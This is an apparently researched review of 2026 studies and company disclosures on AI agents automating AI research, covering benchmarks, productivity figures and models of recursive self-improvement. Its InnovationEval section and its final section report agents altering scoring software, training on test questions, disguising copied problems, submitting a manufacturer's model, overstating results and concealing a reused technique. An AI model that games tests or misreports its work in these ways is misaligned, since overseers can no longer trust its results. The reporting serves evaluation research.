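AutoTrainess, the set of tools and written procedures that Yu and colleagues built for agents, raised GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench from 23.21% to 26.94%. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was larger, from 12.13% to 19.58%. Yu and colleagues also removed one group of tools at a time and tested the agent on a single base model, Qwen3-4B:

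| Version of the agent | Score on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| All tools | 32.6% |
| Without data tools | 29.1% |
| No special tools at all | 26.7% |
| Without logging and planning tools | 24.1% |
| Without evaluation tools | 24.0% |
| Without training tools | 20.2% |

Three of the incomplete versions did worse than an agent with no special tools. The parts seem to depend on each other. Without the training tools, for instance, the agent's evaluation commands failed more often, apparently because it lost track of where the finished models were.

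The gain for GPT-5.4 is less certain than the gain for DeepSeek. Rank and colleagues measured 20.2% for GPT-5.4 without special tools, three points below Yu and colleagues' figure for the same model and scaffold. The two teams used different chips and possibly different settings, but this three-point difference is almost as large as the 3.7 points that the tools added.

### Sticking to the first plan

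Ten hours is long enough for an agent to try several approaches. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to find out whether agents do so. It distinguishes an agent's strategy (the training algorithm, the source of the data and the order of the training stages) from its execution, which is the rest of the work, such as formatting data, adjusting the learning rate and fixing bugs.

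If a run τ keeps its initial strategy s₁ throughout, its shortfall has two parts:

V* − V(τ) = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V(τ)]

V(τ) is the run's best score, V*(s₁) is the best possible score with the initial strategy, and V* is the best possible score with any strategy. Suppose an agent reaches 62% with supervised fine-tuning, perfect fine-tuning would give 70%, and adding reinforcement learning could give 80%. The total gap is 18 points, of which 10 come from the strategy and 8 from execution. If the agent keeps the same strategy and only adjusts its settings, it can gain at most 8 points. The equation is true by definition, and nobody knows V* for a real task, but it helps show what kind of effort could still improve the score.

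Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at execution. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold went through four versions of a fine-tuning script in four hours and raised a model's score on school arithmetic from 10% to 65%. But only 900 of the 1,338 runs started any training that the researchers could verify, so the description fits about two thirds of the runs.

Once training had begun, agents almost never changed strategy. Lim and colleagues compared 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs and found a change in 74 (2.1%). Even on competition mathematics, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of cases. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started by fine-tuning all of a model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small number of weights. This difference held for every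 combination of base model and benchmark.

The low figure is weak evidence by itself, because persistence is sensible if the first strategy is the best one available. Lim and colleagues ran experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, using one base model and three benchmarks. They first supplied what an experienced engineer would have: a journal of past results, a library of training recipes, and a separate evaluator agent that examined each model and made suggestions. The average score rose from 33.3% to 48.6%, closing 75% of the gap to the official model, up from 49%.

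The agent kept the same strategy, adopting all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming benchmark, the evaluator repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning had stopped helping, according to the journal. The agent wrote a reinforcement learning script but never ran it, and produced 14 fine-tuned versions in a row. Extra computation did not change the strategy either. On competition mathematics, using about 14 million more tokens led to one additional correct answer, which could have been chance.

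Human advice before training changed the agent's starting strategy, but the agent still stuck with one strategy after it stopped improving. When a reviewer told the agent to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning, it did so competently, reached its best score early, and then kept adjusting that strategy without further gains.

Advice in the middle of a run worked better. For each benchmark, Lim and colleagues went back to a point partway through a completed run and told the agent to switch to a specific strategy. With the same time remaining, the redirected runs beat the originals on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, it reaffirmed its existing strategy every time.

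Lim and colleagues conclude that agents fall short because they don't decide to reconsider a strategy. The researchers also gave the agent a good alternative, which could itself have helped, though the evaluator had named alternatives too and the agent had ignored them. The main weakness is the small number of cases. The researchers redirected one randomly selected run per benchmark and chose both the moment and the new strategy, so 17.44 points is an example of what a timely instruction can do, not an estimate of its usual effect.

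### Inventing a training technique

InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye ran at Epoch AI, tests whether agents can invent a post-training technique. PostTrainBench cannot show this, because familiar methods are enough to raise its scores. In InnovationEval, agents start from a strong existing method and have to develop a new one that beats it. Their results are compared with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, 300 times the allowance for one PostTrainBench run. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training or had internet access.

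Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after comparing the methods at similar training times and excluding gains from lucky reruns. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had copied. Both agents overstated how successful and original their results were.

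Newer models came out before the study was finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so they only had to implement the technique, not invent it. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention this in its write-up, although it had searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

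A single paper is a narrow basis for comparison, and it favours the human side. People published SDPO because it worked, and the test does not count researchers who spent a similar budget on ideas that failed. This objection is weaker for the runs in which the models already knew the technique. They still could not reproduce its full benefit, so coming up with ideas was not the only difficulty.

### Open research questions

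Many research projects have no score to improve, so the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer and whether the evidence is good enough. Some developers have tested agents on such work by submitting the agents' papers to peer review. In 2025, for example, a version of the AI Scientist produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider peer review a weak measure of agents' research ability. A developer can submit many cheaply produced papers and announce only those accepted. Reviewers also disagree with each other. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, their decisions differed on about a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues instead use "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question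 of an unpublished paper and the researchers who wrote it grade the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

Two shadow evaluations used papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One concerned the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other concerned detecting when new data no longer resembles what a tabular-data model was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 for its own running costs, a separate budget for chips, and several AI reviewing tools.

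The agents did all the engineering except for one software fault, which people had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, the researchers had asked 12 colleagues whether the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve, and 9 of the 11 who answered expected that they would.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the expert reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the paper on changing data a 1, both clear rejections. David Africa, a reviewer of the personas paper, called the experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

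Both agents began with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. They ended up with their least interesting idea because they had tried the most ambitious one first. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could see the balance and had been told to use it.

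The agents' own review tool rejected every draft over about 15 rounds and identified many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing course. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The rejections are weak evidence that models judge research better than they do it, because a tool that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

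The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also covered only two projects. To check whether the scaffold had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and nearly all of them recurred. Lim and colleagues found similar behaviour in much shorter tasks that were scored automatically, which makes it less likely that the failures were peculiar to these two papers.

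### Time horizons and comparisons with people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to put many different tasks on one scale. It has skilled people attempt the tasks and measures difficulty by the time they need. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person a working day. The figure does not mean that the model can work unattended for eight hours or be trusted with a day's work.

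In METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

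In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored and considered useless. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America points to the limits of reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

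Most research today combines human and machine work, which tests of an agent working alone do not measure. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the experiment compared two models on one well-defined task, it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI, or whether research as a whole would speed up by as much.

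### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.8, whose papers the experts rejected, did much better in another experiment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents that used it to correct known faults in a model, such as deception or flattering users. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and tried to raise its scores on several safety benchmarks while preserving its general ability. The researchers gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the human ones, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

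The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger, so luck or narrow tuning is unlikely to explain them. People might still have done better with more than one working day.

| Test | Model behind the agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Raise one benchmark score in 10 hours | 23.2%, against 51.1% for official models |
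| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Raise safety scores while preserving ability | Best methods beat those of 28 researchers |
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol | Invent a technique with 3,000 hours of chip time | 15% of the human paper's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Answer an open question in six days | Experts rejected both papers |

Opus 4.8 took part in both a clear success and a clear failure, so the kind of task must matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method, see its score and try again, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves whether an experiment's results were conclusive.

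A fixed score is not enough, however, because InnovationEval also had one. InnovationEval started from a strong method, so well-known techniques could add little. *MLS-Bench*, a benchmark of 140 tasks, is also designed to separate invention from the application of known methods. An agent can change only one component of a machine learning system, and the improvement has to hold under other conditions and at larger scales.

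The choice of human comparison also affects how good an agent looks. Expert teams make official post-trained models using thousands of hours of chip time, so an agent could be a capable engineer and still produce a far worse model in ten hours. Chen and colleagues' volunteers had a single day and no such resources. An employer would probably first want to know how the agent compares with one skilled engineer given the same chip and the same ten hours, but neither comparison shows this.

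Larger time budgets help less than one might expect because agents often leave them unused. In PostTrainBench, agents scored 10–12% after one hour, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five. Rank and colleagues tried giving agents 20 hours but abandoned the experiment when many stopped before the tenth hour. Prime Intellect, an AI company, got agents to work longer by telling them never to stop and repeating the instruction whenever they got stuck. The agents' task was to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in as few steps as possible, on a machine with eight chips. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the experiments in which agents beat a human baseline. The successful changes mostly refined the optimisation procedure, for example by keeping the learning rate high for longer.

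Part of the difference comes from the age of the models. PostTrainBench's first results are for models released up to early 2026, and the models in InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations are some months newer. Scores have generally risen with each generation, but newer models are not always better for experiments. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 because the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 gave less consistent results in trial runs or trained on the test questions. A new model may also have learned about a test's subject in training, which can spoil the test. InnovationEval lost its original purpose once models had learned about SDPO, so Owen and Bye will need a paper that the next generation has not been trained on.

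## What AI developers' own records show

Unlike outside researchers, who can test agents only on tasks they set themselves, developers can also see how much agents contribute to real models. Three developers published figures in 2026: Anthropic in *When AI builds itself* (June), OpenAI in *Research acceleration* (September) and Google in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October). Anthropic and OpenAI described large increases in code, experiments and the use of agents. Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, and the news site Decrypt summarised its figures in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

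| Company | What it counted | Who or what supplied the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Software that attributes lines of code | Over 80% |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Code records | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic | Output with AI, compared with output without it | 130 employees, estimating their own output | 4 times as much (median) |
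| OpenAI | Agents' running time for each workday of human labour | Usage records | 3.1 eight-hour days |
| OpenAI | Successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person intervened | An AI classifier | Over half |
| Google DeepMind, in Decrypt's summary | Code changes that people steered or contributed to | The company's own assessment | About 88% |
| Google DeepMind, in Decrypt's summary | Pace of improvement in its models | An internal capability index | Steady |

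Each company measured itself. Toner and colleagues had warned in January that such disclosures are voluntary and patchy, and that companies may choose figures that help them attract investment. Google may have had a different incentive, because its finding appears in a safety assessment. Several companies' safety frameworks require stricter precautions once models can automate AI research, so a finding of little acceleration is convenient for a company in such an assessment.

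### Code and agents' working time

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its Claude models wrote only a few per cent of the company's merged code, which is code accepted into its shared software. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Neither percentage measures how much of the thinking Claude did, because an engineer may spend a morning deciding what a program should do and then have Claude write all of it in ten minutes.

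The eightfold increase in code per engineer warrants more caution. Anthropic compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another. Output was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb, so the two baselines should give somewhat different results. The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

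Some of the extra code also comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not speed up the next model by four years, because no one had planned to spend that time on them.

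OpenAI added up the running time of agents across its research organisation and divided it into eight-hour workdays. The total was smaller than the organisation's human labour until June 2026, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as large. A researcher who leaves four agents running for eight hours adds four workdays to the count, whether or not the agents produce anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

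Agent use is also very uneven. By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at the prices outside customers pay. A tenth of the staff used more than $7,000 a day. These figures cover everyone in the organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

A decline in requests for help at OpenAI is less striking but better evidence that the agents are useful. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers would probably keep asking colleagues for help if the agents' answers did not work. Experiments per active experimenter also reached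 a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which would have raised the number anyway.

### From finished tasks to research decisions

Employees' estimates come closer to measuring productivity than lines of code do. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using the model Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites findings by METR that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Toner and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

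Both companies had AI models grade the agents' everyday work. At Anthropic, a session counted as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. One such task began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the job would have taken a person two to three days of work.

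OpenAI uses a looser standard, under which a task can succeed even if a person had to step in. Success rates rose there too between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This reliance on help is consistent with OpenAI's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

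Claude's most dramatic results come from tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small model without changing what the code does. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean real training would run 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other and with people is more informative because they all started from the same code.

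Anthropic's agents have also worked on an open problem in AI safety, namely whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score in this project was the share of a performance gap that the researchers or agents recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would give 64.6%, and recovering 97% would give 79.4%. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%.

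The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computation, while two people working normal hours for a week would put in about 80 hours. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The successful method did not transfer cleanly to models of commercial size. Like the safety experiments by Chen and colleagues, the project suited agents because they could check each idea against a score.

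Anthropic also tried to measure judgement where no score existed. It searched records of real research sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and found 129. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better in 51% of comparisons, and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

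The selection strongly favours the models, because in all 129 cases the researcher's choice had room for improvement. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates both apply to Mythos Preview, it would beat the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions had room for improvement. The judge also had the results of the researcher's path, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, since each model faced the same 129 moments.

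In September Anthropic published a broader index of Claude's role, which showed Claude leading 26% of the company's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code well before it could lead most of the research, although the 80% figure for code and the 26% figure for research and development are a few months apart.

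OpenAI says people there still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using categories developed by Epoch AI, and found that high-level planning made up very little of it. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while its code may take thousands of lines. The company's description of what people decide is more useful here than the count.

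### Google DeepMind's steady trend

According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code too, but Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google found that agents were automating some parts of research, with people still involved.

The 88% figure covers every code change in which a person had to steer the agent or contribute something, so agents handled about 12% without such help. An agent may write every line of a change and still need an engineer to tell it that its first approach was wrong. The share of code that AI writes can therefore approach 100% while people stay involved in most of the work.

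Google DeepMind relied on its capability index to assess the overall pace of progress. The index combines results from many tests into one score, so the company can plot its models over time. If automation were making research much faster, the plotted line should become steeper, but it rose at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

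The steady trend is evidence against a large speed-up of the whole process, and the index is the only one of the three companies' measures meant to capture it. Agents may still have contributed, because progress might have slowed without them if each further gain is harder than the last. An index can also hide a change in pace if its tests become too easy for the best models.

The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the strict sense, the term means that AI systems develop better successors, which develop better ones in turn, with little or no human work. Kavukcuoglu used it for AI helping to build its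 successors, so people could still be steering most of the work. ABC News notes that leading companies define the term differently, and that some apply it to any feedback from AI on improving a model.

The interview may also reflect work done after the October report. More frequent releases could leave the index on the same trend line if each release were a smaller improvement. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though, and is no reason to discard the October finding.

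### Why faster coding may not mean faster research

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once one separates the speed of a task from the speed of a whole project. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up S when a share p of the original working time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of the work goes eight times faster, all of the work together goes 1 / (0.1 + 0.1125) = 4.7 times faster, compared with 1.8 times if only half of it speeds up that much.

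| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 8 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: two for writing code, three for planning and judging results, and five for waiting while models train. If agents make the coding eight times faster, it takes a quarter of a week, and the project still takes 8.25 weeks. The laboratory can truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code, and does so eight times faster, even though the research as a whole is only about 1.2 times faster.

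The law also provides a rough check on Anthropic's poll. If AI makes the work it helps with eight times faster, total output would rise fourfold only if AI helped with work that used to take about 86% of employees' time. Either Claude speeds up a lot of work besides coding, which is plausible given how well it finds faults and runs experiments, or the employees' estimates are too high.

Anthropic has already hit this kind of bottleneck because people cannot review code as quickly as agents write it. The company now also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. This is a useful extra check, but in a test on Anthropic's past code, the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public website. Anthropic's staff also have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

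Such bottlenecks matter more as everything else speeds up. In the example where 90% of the work goes eight times faster, the remaining 10% rises from a tenth of the total time to almost half. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its own researchers' effort. The table also shows why full automation would matter so much. With agents that are 100 times faster than people, automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the overall speed-up from 9 times to 50 times.

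Amdahl's law assumes the work stays the same. But people may use the time they save to run extra experiments, as at OpenAI, or agents may add work by producing code that somebody has to check. The calculation therefore gives only a rough idea of the effect on a real laboratory.

### Whether the gains compound

An AI laboratory that works faster can build better agents, which may then speed up its work further. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Toner and colleagues discussed this possibility at a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

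The outcome depends partly on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. A simple model makes this precise. Let A be the amount of research that AI systems can do per month on a fixed stock of chips, and let E be all the research done so far. Suppose that every doubling of E doubles A r times, and that AI systems do all the research. In suitable units,

A = E^r and dE/dt = A

Each doubling of A then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the previous one. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6. In the equations, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, although physical limits would end the process long before that. If r is 0.5, the first three doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, so progress keeps slowing even though no human is holding it up. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

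Toner and colleagues call these two outcomes "explosion" and "fizzle". Both involve a high degree of automation, so a high share of AI-led research is not enough to distinguish them. Nobody knows the value of r for AI research, and it could change as researchers use up the easier ideas. Past progress is a poor guide to it because the number of researchers, the quality of their tools and the supply of chips all grew at the same time.

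The model also leaves out a serious obstacle, limited computing power. An agent may think of a hundred new training methods in an hour, but testing them requires chips. If every useful idea takes a fixed amount of experimentation, doubling the number of agents mostly lengthens the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. OpenAI names computing power as a limit on progress and expects it may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

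After new security restrictions on OpenAI's Astra model in August, the computing power that researchers gave to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the fall by moving chips to other models. They evidently had other experiments ready to run, which suggests that demand for chips inside OpenAI is high.

People who expect an explosion can reply that better researchers need less computation for each discovery. Agents could test ideas on smaller models, end hopeless runs sooner and write faster code, so the same chips would support more experiments. Google's AlphaEvolve has already cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, as Anthropic's supervision project showed, so a laboratory still needs some large experiments. The projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied also suggest that poor judgement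 may hold present agents back more than a shortage of chips does.

Anthropic responds to the claim that human judgement is the bottleneck by arguing that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says agents are already good at this, and that each person could direct much more work than before even if Claude never learned to choose good research questions. It adds that models might eventually acquire judgement too, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

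The argument that most research is routine is persuasive, but it makes the supply of chips a bigger problem. Anthropic itself says that progress depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast. If so, automating researchers' work is only part of the task. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods.

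Anthropic considers two other futures. In one, progress stalls because current methods reach their limits or because chips and electricity run short. The company thinks this is unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving yet. In the other, AI does most of the development while people continue to choose the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards this second future.

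Toner and colleagues describe two further models in which people remain necessary. In their Amdahl's law model, AI automates some activities, such as coding and running experiments, but not others, such as devising whole research programmes, and the unautomated activities slow the rest. In the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research may become very fast, but people keep moving to the new tasks.

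Outside experts also disagree about how much has changed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Thickstun thinks earlier attempts to have models improve other models brought small gains and no great creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. Aguirre stresses that AI works far faster than people, so the process speeds up as AI takes over more of it.

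### Evidence that could decide between the models

The workshop's participants found it hard to name evidence that would change the other side's mind. In 2025, for instance, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the models to the computer. Evidence of progress was also ambiguous. A rise in the share of tasks that were automated could mean that the rest would soon follow, or that developers had automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check.

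Yet the four models do predict different combinations of results, and a company could look for them in its own records.

| Model | What the records would show if it were right |
|---|---|
| Explosion | People do less and less of the work, and models improve faster and faster even without a faster growth in chips |
| Fizzle | People do less and less of the work, but improvement slows down |
| Amdahl's law | Coding and experiments speed up greatly, while the same few human tasks or resources set the overall pace |
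| Expanding pie | People stay busy, but with new kinds of tasks that did not exist a year earlier |

The disclosures so far fit the Amdahl's law model best. Anthropic has bottlenecks in review, OpenAI's agents need frequent steering, and Google DeepMind has automated much of its work without speeding up overall. But an explosion would probably look much the same in its early stages, before agents could do the tasks that limit the overall pace. Agents' progress on those tasks therefore matters more than another rise in the share of code that AI writes.

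Toner and colleagues propose several measures. One is "effective compute", which tracks how much less computation a developer needs to reach a fixed training error as its methods improve. Unlike a general capability index, this would separate better research from a bigger supply of chips. Companies could also report how often people intervene in tasks of different sizes, how they divide spending between staff and computation, and how much of their computation goes to experiments that AI designed. Hiring could provide another clue. A company that stopped hiring junior engineers but kept looking for senior scientists would presumably expect to automate engineering first. If automation went quickly, however, people could lose their role in research before hiring visibly changed.

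Tests outside the companies could follow the same progression. Toner and colleagues order the abilities needed for AI research from engineering to conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for strategy or for coming up with ideas, but Owen and Bye's InnovationEval has since begun to test the latter ability. The time models take to move from one stage to the next may give some warning of when they will reach the last, but agents might master strategy only shortly before they could automate everything.

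The dispute also matters for oversight. If agents do more of the research, people will have fewer readable records of how a model was developed and less time to examine them. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand over more research to agents even if the companies dislike the effects. A company could also keep its best model for its own research, and outsiders might then learn of a rapid acceleration only after it had happened.

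Governments could require companies to disclose the main measures, perhaps with sensitive details going only to officials. Workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally, but Toner and colleagues note that strict legal duties might make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. OpenAI supports a legal requirement to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in an essay published at the same time as the company's figures. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

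## Documented failures of automated training

Agents that train models have trained them on test questions, reported chance gains as real improvements, left inconvenient facts out of their reports and used access in ways their instructions prohibited. Faults can also pass from one model to another through training data without any agent breaking a rule. Most of the well-documented cases come from tests, because researchers who run a test can read everything the agent did and publish it. Companies release much less about how they train their commercial models.

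### Training on the test

PostTrainBench forbids agents from training on the test questions or swapping in another model. In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent altered the scoring software to inflate its results, and another downloaded a finished model. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and added a judge.

The judge is itself an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex. It receives the code from a run, is told that a student wrote it, and gives separate verdicts on the data and the model. Agents may look at the test questions and train on similar datasets. If the judge cannot tell whether the training data overlap with the test, its instructions are to class the data as forbidden.

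Among the agents that Rank and colleagues added later, five received a total of 23 contamination flags from the judge. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, received 12 of them in 84 runs. Eight of its flags were for HumanEval, the test of short Python programs, which accounted for only 12 of its runs (three for each of four base models). None of its flags involved SmolLM3-3B, so if no run received two flags, the judge disqualified eight of the agent's nine HumanEval runs on the other three base models.

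The crudest method was to train on the test itself. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of the science benchmark GPQA, repeated ten times, and left a comment in its code that the purpose was overfitting. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training scripts and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. It also looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to match. This is close to what the rules allow, since agents may view the questions, and AutoTrainess has its agent inspect test examples for much the same reason. In one run, after several training attempts produced unusable results, Kimi K2.5 stopped training and submitted the manufacturer's finished model, which it admitted in a comment.

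Some violations were probably mistakes. In the public copy of the function-calling benchmark, a portion labelled "train" contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on it. Rank and colleagues accept that the judge can miss violations and flag false ones, so its 23 verdicts are not proven violations.

They suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often because they are better at finding ways to exploit a test. Their own results offer little support for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored about 10% and received several flags. Newer models still break the rules, as Lim and colleagues' trial runs showed.

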